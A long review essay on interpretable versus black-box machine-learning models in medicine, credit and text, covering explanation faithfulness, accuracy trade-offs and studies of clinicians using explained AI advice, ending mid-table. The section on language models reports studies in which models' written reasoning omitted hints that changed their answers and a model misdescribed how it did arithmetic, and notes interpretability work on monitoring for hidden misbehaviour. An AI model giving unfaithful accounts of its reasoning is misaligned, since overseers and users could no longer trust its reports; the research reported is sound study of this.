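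They reply to Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that images are a special case, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own, unlike an entry in a health record. If an explanation attributes a prediction to a patient's glucose and body mass index, the doctor knows what those are and can consider whether they make sense as reasons for it. This helps with the interpretability gap but not with faithfulness, because the doctor still does not know whether the model used those values as the explanation describes.

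The reply also makes it harder to defend keeping a black box and explaining it. Post hoc explanations make most sense for structured data, where Rudin thinks a readable model will usually do just as well, and are least convincing for images, where the case for a black box is strongest. Cinà and colleagues themselves recommend a simple interpretable model whenever possible.

### How much of a model an explanation retains

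In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer measure one part of this dispute, which is how well an explanation describes a model's use of its inputs. They reason that if the description is accurate, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They add up each input's effect, as given in the explanation, and compare the total with the black box's output on new cases. They fit only the overall level, so a good score cannot come from extra learning.

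Suppose the four kinds of patient in the earlier example are equally common, so the average risk is 30%. Patients with A have an average risk of 40%, and those without it 20%, so A moves the prediction up or down by 10 points. For B the averages are 45% and 15%, so B moves it by 15 points. Adding or subtracting these amounts from the average risk gives the rebuilt predictions.

| Patient | Black box | Rebuilt from the explanation |
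|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 5% |
| A only | 20% | 25% |
| B only | 30% | 35% |
| Both | 60% | 55% |

Selbæk and Hammer score the match with R², which is 1 if the rebuilt predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than giving everyone the average. Here it is about 0.93, even though the explanation omits the dangerous combination of A and B. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent of one another, as in this example, no other way of adding up separate effects can score higher.

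They ran the test on 13 real datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, spam and wine quality, with four kinds of black box. SHAP scored 0.798 on average and LIME 0.540. LIME's score rose to 0.762 when they let the size of each effect vary, so LIME had captured much of the pattern but understated it. When they shuffled SHAP's effects among the input values, its score fell below zero, which confirms that the score depends on the explanation's content.

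They also checked how well the rebuilt predictions matched what really happened, using the AUC.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Weighted sum of the inputs | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the values, so a person can inspect every part of it. The black box was more accurate than the additive model, and SHAP conveyed nearly as much about the outcome as the additive model did. Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin.

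Rudin could use the same figures to argue the opposite. The additive model predicted slightly better than the SHAP explanation, and its curves show exactly how it calculates its predictions. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions, which are effects that arise only from a combination of inputs. An additive explanation cannot show these effects, so a hospital that kept the black box for the extra 0.017 would get an explanation that leaves out the source of that gain.

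A high score also doesn't prove that an explanation gives the right reasons, since a surrogate that used race in place of criminal history could score well too. The test averages SHAP's results over many people, so it measures how well SHAP explains the model overall, not how well it explains the result in one patient's file. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the test doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the explanation.

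Their most practical finding is about how researchers grade explanations. They deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether six quality scores rated the damaged versions lower. Their own score and two older ones ranked the intact version higher more than 95% of the time. Two others, which favor explanations that are short or concentrated on few inputs, ranked the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. The AMA wants an independent body to certify that medical algorithms are explainable. If that body used one of those two scores, it would tend to approve the worse explanations.

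### The reasons that language models write

Rudin's alternative is rarely available for large language models. A points score can predict strokes, but it cannot draft a discharge letter or find the error in a program. People who want a language model's abilities therefore have to explain a black box, rely on tests of it, or do without those abilities.

The easiest explanation to obtain is the one the model writes itself. Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. This is more than a post hoc explanation, because the model uses the text it has already written as input for what comes next, so the reasoning can help produce the answer. But the chain of thought can omit the factors that most influenced that answer.

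Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer without learning that the hint had influenced it.

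Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning is most informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it, and as models improve, fewer problems are that hard.

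### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained network compute. Researchers record the activity inside a model as it answers, look for patterns that correspond to concepts, and then alter a pattern to see whether the answer changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas in an intermediate step before the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

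This is better evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect. The same method also showed that the model's explanation of its own arithmetic was false. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. However, the researchers said their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

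Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for speeding up interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that developers cannot rule out deception or other dangerous tendencies in systems they do not understand, and that opacity also keeps AI out of uses such as mortgage decisions, which must legally be explained. He expected extremely powerful systems as early as 2026 or 2027, so he thought researchers had little time. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, somewhat as a brain scan reveals disease.

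Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the following month that the field was unlikely to achieve such reliability. Researchers may find signs of deception, but if they find none, they can't tell whether the model is honest or their tools missed something. He would use interpretability as one safeguard among several. He disputes the hope for a dependable test more than the case for research, and Amodei could answer that an imperfect scan is still worth having.

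Nanda's team has since changed its plans accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving particular safety problems. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models completely. The team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for misbehaviour that its written reasoning does not reveal, and tracing the causes of incidents after they happen. Lindsey's reason is that this work is increasingly necessary, which does not imply that the team considers complete understanding impossible.

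Some researchers have become more hopeful about understanding neural networks in detail. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a 26,000-word post by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had long been pessimistic. In an early image-recognition network, one artificial neuron responded to both cats and cars, which looked like evidence that the network was too tangled to understand. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that both contain, and that researchers may have misread other networks in the same way. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

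As of December 2026, researchers can sometimes identify a concept that influenced a model's answer and prove that it did by intervening in the model, but they cannot fully explain to a doctor why a model recommended one drug over another, or certify that a model has no hidden faults.

### Language models built to be readable

Some developers try to make the network itself easier to read instead of explaining it afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models while forcing almost all the parameters to be zero, so that each part connected to only a few others. One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers traced the few parts that did this and confirmed that they were enough for the task.

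This applies the moderate version of Rudin's programme to language. The researchers estimated that such models needed at least a hundred times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and theirs were tiny by commercial standards. The 2026 proposal to restrict which networks training can produce has the same aim. Even a readable model that matched the ones people already use would have millions of parts, so people might still need software to summarise them, and that summary could be unfaithful too.

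## Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin and London would have much less to argue about if interpretable models always predicted as well as black boxes. The best-known illustration of the view that more explainable models perform worse is a chart that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, published in 2016 when it announced a programme on explainable AI. The chart placed neural networks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, decision trees the reverse, and other methods along a slope between them.

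Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data. Its axes have no units, and nobody can tell which algorithms, applied to which problem, would produce it. In slides for the Philadelphia Fed, she calls it "phony baloney". DARPA claimed little for the chart, which Gunning and Aha reprint in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* as a "notional graph" of what "seems to be an inherent tension". DARPA did not regard the trade-off as fixed, since one of the programme's three strategies was to develop interpretable models that still performed well.

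### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of whether interpretability reduces accuracy needs the best interpretable method available. Rudin objects to comparing CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and attributing the difference to interpretability. On one of seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost, a popular black box, scored 0.638, where 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, scored only 0.224, and a decision tree scored 0.448, but the researchers' own interpretable neural network scored 0.634. Someone who tried only logistic regression would have thought that interpretability lowered the score by almost two-thirds.

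Researchers also have to put equal effort into tuning each model, which means choosing its settings. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried about 200 combinations of settings for most of their models. Deep networks caught up with older methods only when the researchers gave them more computing time and combined several versions of each, so a hastier test would have ranked the models differently. Researchers then need to test the models on new data, ideally from other places.

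The hardest requirement to meet is a stated measure of interpretability. A researcher can count the branches of a decision tree or the terms in a sum, but Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, conclude that nobody can objectively compare the interpretability of different types of model. A study can therefore report how much accuracy a tree with seven branches loses, but not how much accuracy interpretable models lose in general.

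### The FICO contest

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 loan applicants and challenged researchers to predict who would fail to repay and to explain the predictions. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the contest asked for a black box with an explanation, and one team broke the rules by submitting an interpretable model. The team, which included Rudin, describes the model in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018).

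The model starts from 23 facts about the applicant and turns each into points. If a low value is risky, the model might add points for a value below 75, more for one below 50, and still more for one below 10. No step can subtract points, so a worse value never lowers the estimated risk.

It then sorts the facts into ten sub-scores, each with one to four facts on a single theme, such as late payments. It adds up the points in each group and converts the total into a probability of default with an S-shaped curve:

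probability = 1 / (1 + e^−total)

Each sub-score is thus a small model. For one applicant, an "external risk estimate" below 63 by itself gave a risk of 81.9%. To combine the sub-scores, the model multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results to a constant and puts the total through the same curve. The figures below are invented.

| Sub-score | Its own estimate of the risk | Weight | Contribution |
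|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.80 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Age of accounts | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| The other eight | | | 2.8 |
| Constant | | | −5.0 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

A total of 1.0 means a 73% risk of default. If the applicant's payment record improved enough to halve the first estimate to 0.40, that estimate's contribution would fall to 1.0, which would lower the total to 0 and the risk to 50%. She can check this herself, which she could not do with a list of SHAP values.

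The model was right 73.8% of the time and had an AUC of 0.806, against about 73% and 0.80 for the best black-box models. The team averaged its results over five random splits of the data, training on 80% of applicants and testing on the rest. In a test group of about 2,000, a lead of 0.8 percentage points is about 16 people, which could be luck, so the result is best read as a tie.

Chen and colleagues had expected the models to have similar accuracy because all 23 inputs were already meaningful, and they think most algorithms perform about equally well on such data. One input, the "external risk estimate", appears to be a score itself. If its formula is secret, the applicant can follow the lender's arithmetic but can't see how one of its most important numbers was calculated.

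### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Contests like FICO's give everyone the same data, but an analyst on a real project can correct it. Rudin gives the example of the New York manhole project, whose data included free-text notes on faults, old accounting records for cables and results from a new inspection programme. Engineers who could read the model helped her team correct the data. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more from correcting the data than from switching algorithms.

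Rudin concludes that the trade-off can run backwards, with more interpretability leading to more accuracy. A benchmark on fixed tables cannot measure this benefit.

### The INSEAD comparison

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp tested the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on 90 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They limited the interpretable models to seven elements, such as rules or terms in a sum. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that on almost 70% of the datasets, an interpretable model could replace a black box "without sacrificing accuracy".

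The study's detailed results are less favourable to interpretable models than its summary. The best black box scored higher than the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The summary is compatible with these results only if it leaves out small losses or uses a different measure. The detailed results rely mainly on a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Most of the differences were small, but a few were very large, and on a few datasets the interpretable model was far ahead.

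The black box tended to have a larger advantage when no straight line could separate the two outcomes, and a smaller one when much of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. This fits Rudin's theory that noise makes simple models competitive. Where the black box was ahead, the researchers could usually make the simple model more accurate by training it to imitate the black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes, possibly because the black box had already filtered out some of the noise.

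Both sides of this comparison could have been stronger. The black boxes did not include boosted trees, which usually do very well on structured data. The interpretable models did not include additive models or algorithms such as CORELS that search for the best short list of rules, and one of the methods dated from 1995. A limit of seven elements would also exclude the FICO model, which has 23 inputs. The study is good evidence that a very short model often loses little accuracy, but it is not good evidence of how much accuracy is lost by requiring only that a person can follow the model.

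### The kidney study of October 2026

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from dead donors were never transplanted. Each kidney is offered to the people on a priority list in order, and it deteriorates while hospitals turn it down. The organisation that places it can offer it out of sequence to find someone who will accept it, but then people higher on the list lose their turn. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system to identify the kidneys that justify going out of sequence, by predicting whether anyone will accept within the first 100 offers.

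They counted leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue as twice as bad as needlessly removing an easy one, so a kidney should stay if its chance of early acceptance is at least two-thirds. Their system uses a decision tree and a separate set of 80 rules, each with a range of uncertainty. If a rule puts the chance between 92% and 94%, the kidney stays. If the range is 3% to 7%, the kidney is removed from the queue. A range of 49% to 71% includes the two-thirds threshold, so that rule doesn't give a decision. When neither method is certain, or they give opposite answers, the system refers the decision to a person. In the test, XGBoost made those decisions instead.

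Pollack and colleagues tested the system on 21,574 kidneys from donors they had not used in training. The last two columns give the share of correct decisions.

| | Share of kidneys | Interpretable rules | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rule set both certain | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree certain | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rule set certain | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither certain, or in conflict | 6.5% | no decision | 70.4% |
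| All kidneys | 100% | 80.2%, with XGBoost's help | 81.5% |

The interpretable rules lost almost no accuracy on four kidneys in five. Most of the loss came from the 14% on which only one method was certain. The system could avoid much of that loss by sending those kidneys to a person as well, but this would more than triple the share needing individual review, from 6.5% to about 21%.

Even an overall difference of 1.3 percentage points translates into missed kidneys. Of the 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality in the test set that nobody had transplanted, XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 for faster placement and the interpretable system 1,920, a difference of 159. The interpretable system didn't make up for this with fewer false alarms, since it also removed slightly more easy-to-place kidneys from the queue. A flag doesn't guarantee a transplant, so the difference could have meant at most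 159 lost transplants, but London could fairly cite it against a blanket preference for simple models.

Rudin could reply that this was not the best interpretable system possible, because the tree came from CART, the 1984 algorithm she criticizes. She could also object that the models were trained to predict what hospitals used to accept, which is not always what they should have accepted. Pollack and colleagues used a language model to compare 113 of the rules with medical research. It flagged eight for reversal, mostly because recent studies have found that kidneys with a sudden injury can do well after transplant. No doctor has confirmed that these rules should be reversed. If they should be, a model that predicts past decisions more accurately would also reproduce the hospitals' mistakes more closely.

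### Additive models against boosted trees

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed by Microsoft Research, is the strongest interpretable competitor on many tabular datasets. It builds on the same idea as XGBoost, which adds hundreds of small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost's trees can combine any inputs, but an EBM trains each tree on a single input, which makes it an additive model with one curve per input. It then adds a limited number of effects for pairs of inputs.

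Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, reproduce these AUCs from the EBM's own documentation.

| Task | Logistic regression | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether income exceeds $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Detecting card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM's developers had an interest in the result. XGBoost did worse than logistic regression on the heart data, possibly because nobody had tuned it for such a small dataset. But *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also ranks the EBM ahead of XGBoost on a collection of datasets where the task is to predict a quantity.

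Other additive models do less well. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that those that learn their curves with neural networks often perform worse than XGBoost. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of several inputs, but remain competitive on small tables. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients who are old, dehydrated and have weak kidneys. A model with a separate curve for each input would assign some of the risk to everyone with any of these problems, and adding curves for pairs of inputs would still not describe the risk exactly. Selbæk and Hammer's results, an AUC of 0.917 for black boxes and 0.900 for an additive model, suggest that such combinations usually matter, but not much.

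It is hard to know in advance which interpretable method will do best. Billa and colleagues compared 16 of them, none of them black boxes, on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and a method that searches for a short formula usually did best. For yes-or-no outcomes, no ranking held consistently, and the winner could not be predicted from a dataset's characteristics. Rudin proposes that vendors report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem, but a vendor that tried only one method and reported a large gap would have shown very little, because another method might have done better.

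### Networks pretrained for tables

Black-box models for structured data have improved since 2025. Until recently, boosted trees generally beat neural networks on this kind of data, but they now compete with networks that developers train in advance on artificial tables. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used about 32 million such tables in the first stage of training alone (500,000 steps with 64 tables each). A hospital can give such a network a table of past patients and their outcomes, add a new patient, and get a prediction without further training. The prediction is even harder to follow than an ordinary neural network's, because it depends on the whole table of past patients as well as the network's parameters.

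TabArena, a benchmark started by Erickson and colleagues, ranks models on 51 datasets using Elo, the rating system used in chess. A 400-point lead means a model should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues listed the pretrained network TabPFN-3.5 at 1,859 and a tuned version of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program, at 1,410. With that 449-point lead, TabPFN-3.5 should do better than LightGBM on about 93% of datasets. Cheng and colleagues have no obvious reason to favor TabPFN-3.5, since their own network came 11th.

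Elo ratings count wins, however, so a narrow win earns as much credit as an easy one. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the best method for each dataset had, on average, 16.3% less error than tuned CatBoost, another boosted-tree program. If CatBoost had an AUC of 0.80, its error would be 0.20, and a 16.3% cut would raise the AUC to about 0.83. This improvement overstates what a user would gain, because nobody knows beforehand which method will be best for their data.

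In lending, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, an earlier version, had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. The FICO team's model tied with the best black boxes of 2018, but a rerun of the contest today might end differently. In medicine, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports mixed results.

| Data | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
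|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

The network's leads on diabetes and heart disease are smaller than the variation between repeated tests, but it trails on the intensive-care data by more than that variation. A hospital that adopted the newest black box because it topped a general ranking could get worse predictions than an older program would give.

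The new networks may also help interpretable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions* describes using a pretrained network to find which combinations of inputs matter and adding only those to an additive model, which narrows the accuracy gap with black boxes. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that produces the curves of an additive model directly. People can read the finished model in both cases, even though a black box helped build it.

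### Images

Interpretable models for images are neural networks with a restricted form, such as the bird classifier from Rudin's group. Its first layers turn each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, so that similar patches have similar lists. The network also stores prototypes, which are patches from particular training pictures. It scores how closely a new picture matches each prototype, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

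A lump on a mammogram might score 0.9 for similarity to a spiky-edged cancer from the training data, which has a weight of 2, and 0.2 for similarity to a smooth-edged cyst, which has a weight of −1.5. The weighted total is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, which the S-shaped curve converts to an 82% probability of cancer. A radiologist can dispute either match, though she cannot check how the network measured the similarity.

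The bird classifier roughly matched the black boxes, but predicting future breast cancer is harder. Mirai, a neural network from 2021, estimates a woman's risk over the next five years from an ordinary mammogram. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* describes it as largely a black box whose success nobody can fully explain. In a comparison cited in *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, Mirai had an AUC of 0.67, while Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard clinical score, had 0.61.

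Tyrer-Cuzick relies mainly on a woman's personal and family history, while Mirai analyses the image, so that difference can't be attributed to interpretability. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes an earlier experiment by Mirai's developers, in which Tyrer-Cuzick had an AUC of 0.62 and a network that read the mammograms had 0.68. But a logistic regression on ordinary clinical risk factors reached 0.67, so most of the network's apparent advantage disappeared when it was compared with a simple formula better suited to the same patients. Combining the clinical factors with the network gave 0.70, which suggests that the images did add some predictive information.

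To measure how much interpretability itself reduces accuracy, researchers need to compare two models that use the same images. In 2024 a group that included Rudin published AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's first layers but replaces the rest with a comparison of the left and right breasts. It bases its risk estimate on how much matching areas differ, and marks the area that differs most. For cancers within one year, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 and Mirai 0.84. Over five years, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71. AsymMirai kept most of Mirai's ability to rank women by risk, but its AUC was 0.05 lower over both periods, a larger loss than interpretable models usually have on tabular data.

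A model can lose more accuracy than that when it is used on a new population. Mirai scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on the C-index in test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a score of 0.63 for Mexican women, and only 0.55 for those whose mammograms came from one of the two makes of machine. The Mexican sample was small, so the margin of error is wide, and AsymMirai might have lost just as much accuracy. But a clinic in Mexico that chose Mirai for its published scores would not have got the accuracy they implied.

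### Text

For text, whether an understandable model has to be less accurate depends on the task. A hospital that only wants to sort referral letters into urgent and routine can compare the accuracy of a short list of weighted words with that of a language model. For writing a discharge letter, there is still no interpretable model of comparable ability to test, since OpenAI's sparse language models are tiny. INSEAD Knowledge, which otherwise urges companies to try simple models first, accepts that a black box may be the only feasible option for generative AI.

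### When a small gap matters

The difference between an AUC of 0.917 and one of 0.900 means the additive model wrongly ranks 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. A hospital cannot work out from this how many more cases the model would miss, because that depends on where it sets the cut-off. The hospital needs to compare the two models' sensitivity at the same rate of false alarms.

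Suppose a black box finds 90% of cancers and an interpretable model finds 88%, and both raise the same number of false alarms. About six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer.

| | One clinic | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened each year | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cancers | 30 | 6,000 |
| Found by the black box | 27 | 5,400 |
| Found by the interpretable model | 26.4 | 5,280 |
| Extra cancers missed | 0.6 | 120 |

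The clinic would miss about one more cancer every 20 months and would probably never notice. The national programme would miss 120 more a year and would need a strong reason to accept that, such as evidence that radiologists catch more of the interpretable model's mistakes. The same two-point difference would matter less in a tool that only sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans, because she would still read them all.

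For small or noisy tables, such as most data on rearrest, the evidence favours Rudin, and an organisation that wants a black box should have to show what it gains. For large tables where combinations of inputs matter, a gap of one or two percentage points is plausible, and the pretrained networks may widen it. A bank or hospital should measure the gap on its own data with several interpretable methods, since general rankings are a poor guide. For images, interpretable networks can come close, but the loss of accuracy in predicting breast cancer is large enough that a screening programme could reasonably prefer the black box. Buyers cannot yet get an interpretable model that writes text, so they have to decide whether to use a black box for that at all.

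## Do explanations help people rely on AI when they should?

A hospital that gives up some accuracy for a readable model, or adds explanations to a black box, usually hopes its staff will use the advice better. Researchers can test whether they do. An explanation helps if people get better at following right advice or at rejecting wrong advice, without getting equally worse at the other. More trust is not enough, because people may follow bad advice as well as good. Higher accuracy does not prove that the explanation helped either, because if the AI is better at the task than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their scores.

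Some studies cannot show whether explanations help people rely on AI when they should. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers showed only correct advice, so a participant who agreed with everything would have got every case right. Other studies measure only trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, did not change in three, and rose or fell in the other two depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of clinicians said that understanding how an AI produces its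 output increases trust.

### Models that people can read

One hope for readable models is that people who can see the formula will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in experiments with 3,800 lay people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area and distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only a black box. All versions predicted the same prices for the test apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from what people could see.

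People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. The model badly mispriced the last two apartments, which were unusual (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet). People who could see the formula corrected these errors less than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the figures on the screen distracted them from the apartment. Participants who saw all eight weights made the least accurate estimates.

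Rudin can fairly reply that the participants had no expertise in the subject and only a few minutes with the model, whereas the engineers who read her manhole model knew the cables. The experiment is good evidence that a readable formula does not protect casual users, but it is weak evidence about experts who help to build the formula.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies of people using models related to their own work. In one, 168 people who worked in education used models that predict whether a student will fail. In the other, 168 people who worked in property used models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one black box and one interpretable model (a decision tree or a weighted sum), and tried to predict the model's output for a new case and name the model's most important input. On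 average, they did about equally well with both kinds of model, and they rated the interpretable ones more confusing. People who saw a decision tree often chose the question at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

This is weaker evidence against interpretable models than it sounds. Everyone, including the people with the black box, received an overview of how much each input mattered, which nearly gives away the answer to the second task. Each person also did each task only once per model. And the study measured understanding, so it does not show who would have caught a wrong prediction.

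### Doctors with explained advice

Doctors know far more about disease than most people know about apartment prices, so they might make better use of an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases with chest X-rays and asked what had caused each patient's breathing to fail. Half of the AI advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of what the model had relied on.

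The maps correctly showed that the biased model relied on signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians still followed the model. Biased advice cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians can't object to a coloured patch over a rib unless they understand what it means. Explanations therefore need to be understandable as well as faithful to the model, although critics of post hoc methods have concentrated on faithfulness.

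Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a model closer to what Rudin recommends. It works much like her group's bird classifier, but estimates a fetus's age from an ultrasound image. Nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician judged 65 images first without help, then with the model's estimate, and finally with heat maps and the matching training images as well. A third experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), used the same three steps with 35 neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans.

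| Task | No AI | AI's answer | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing failure, ordinary model (accuracy) | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Breathing failure, biased model (accuracy) | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans (accuracy) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of a fetus (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In every row, the explanation improved the average, but by less than the AI's answer had changed it. The researchers could not rule out chance for the biased model, the brain scans or the fetal images. Together, the four small gains may reflect a real benefit that is too slight for studies of this size to confirm.

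The averages also hide large differences between people. One of the ten clinicians in the ultrasound study agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of estimates, but with only ten participants, both changes could be due to chance.

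With explanations, the sonographers ignored the model when it was better than they were more often than they followed it when it was worse. Most critics of AI worry about the second mistake. The model alone was wrong by 9.4 days on average, and the group would have done better by copying it every time. They had good reason to defer to it, because sonographers don't normally estimate age by eye.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. An AI suggestion changed what they prescribed, but adding a list of the factors behind it had no further effect. Doctors who rated the explanation as more useful were no more likely to have been influenced by it. Surveys in which doctors rate explanations may therefore be a poor guide to whether explanations affect their decisions, although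 in the ultrasound study the people who called the explanations helpful tended to improve.

Some explanations do help people rely on AI when they should. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies, of which 11 reported trust that matched the AI's competence. In one of them, the researchers varied whether the advice was right, and clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations made dermatologists more confident but not more accurate. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports that accuracy improved too. The explanations in the first melanoma study named features that dermatologists already look for and marked where they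 were. A doctor can check a claim like that against the picture more easily than she can interpret a patch of colour.

Explanations also seem to matter less than whether the advice is correct and what the clinician already thought of AI. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) compared four influences that researchers commonly study and found that these two were the most consistent.

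### Explanations that language models write

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any prediction, even a wrong one, which makes the test more important. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image classifier advised them and was right about 10 of the 12. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

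| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
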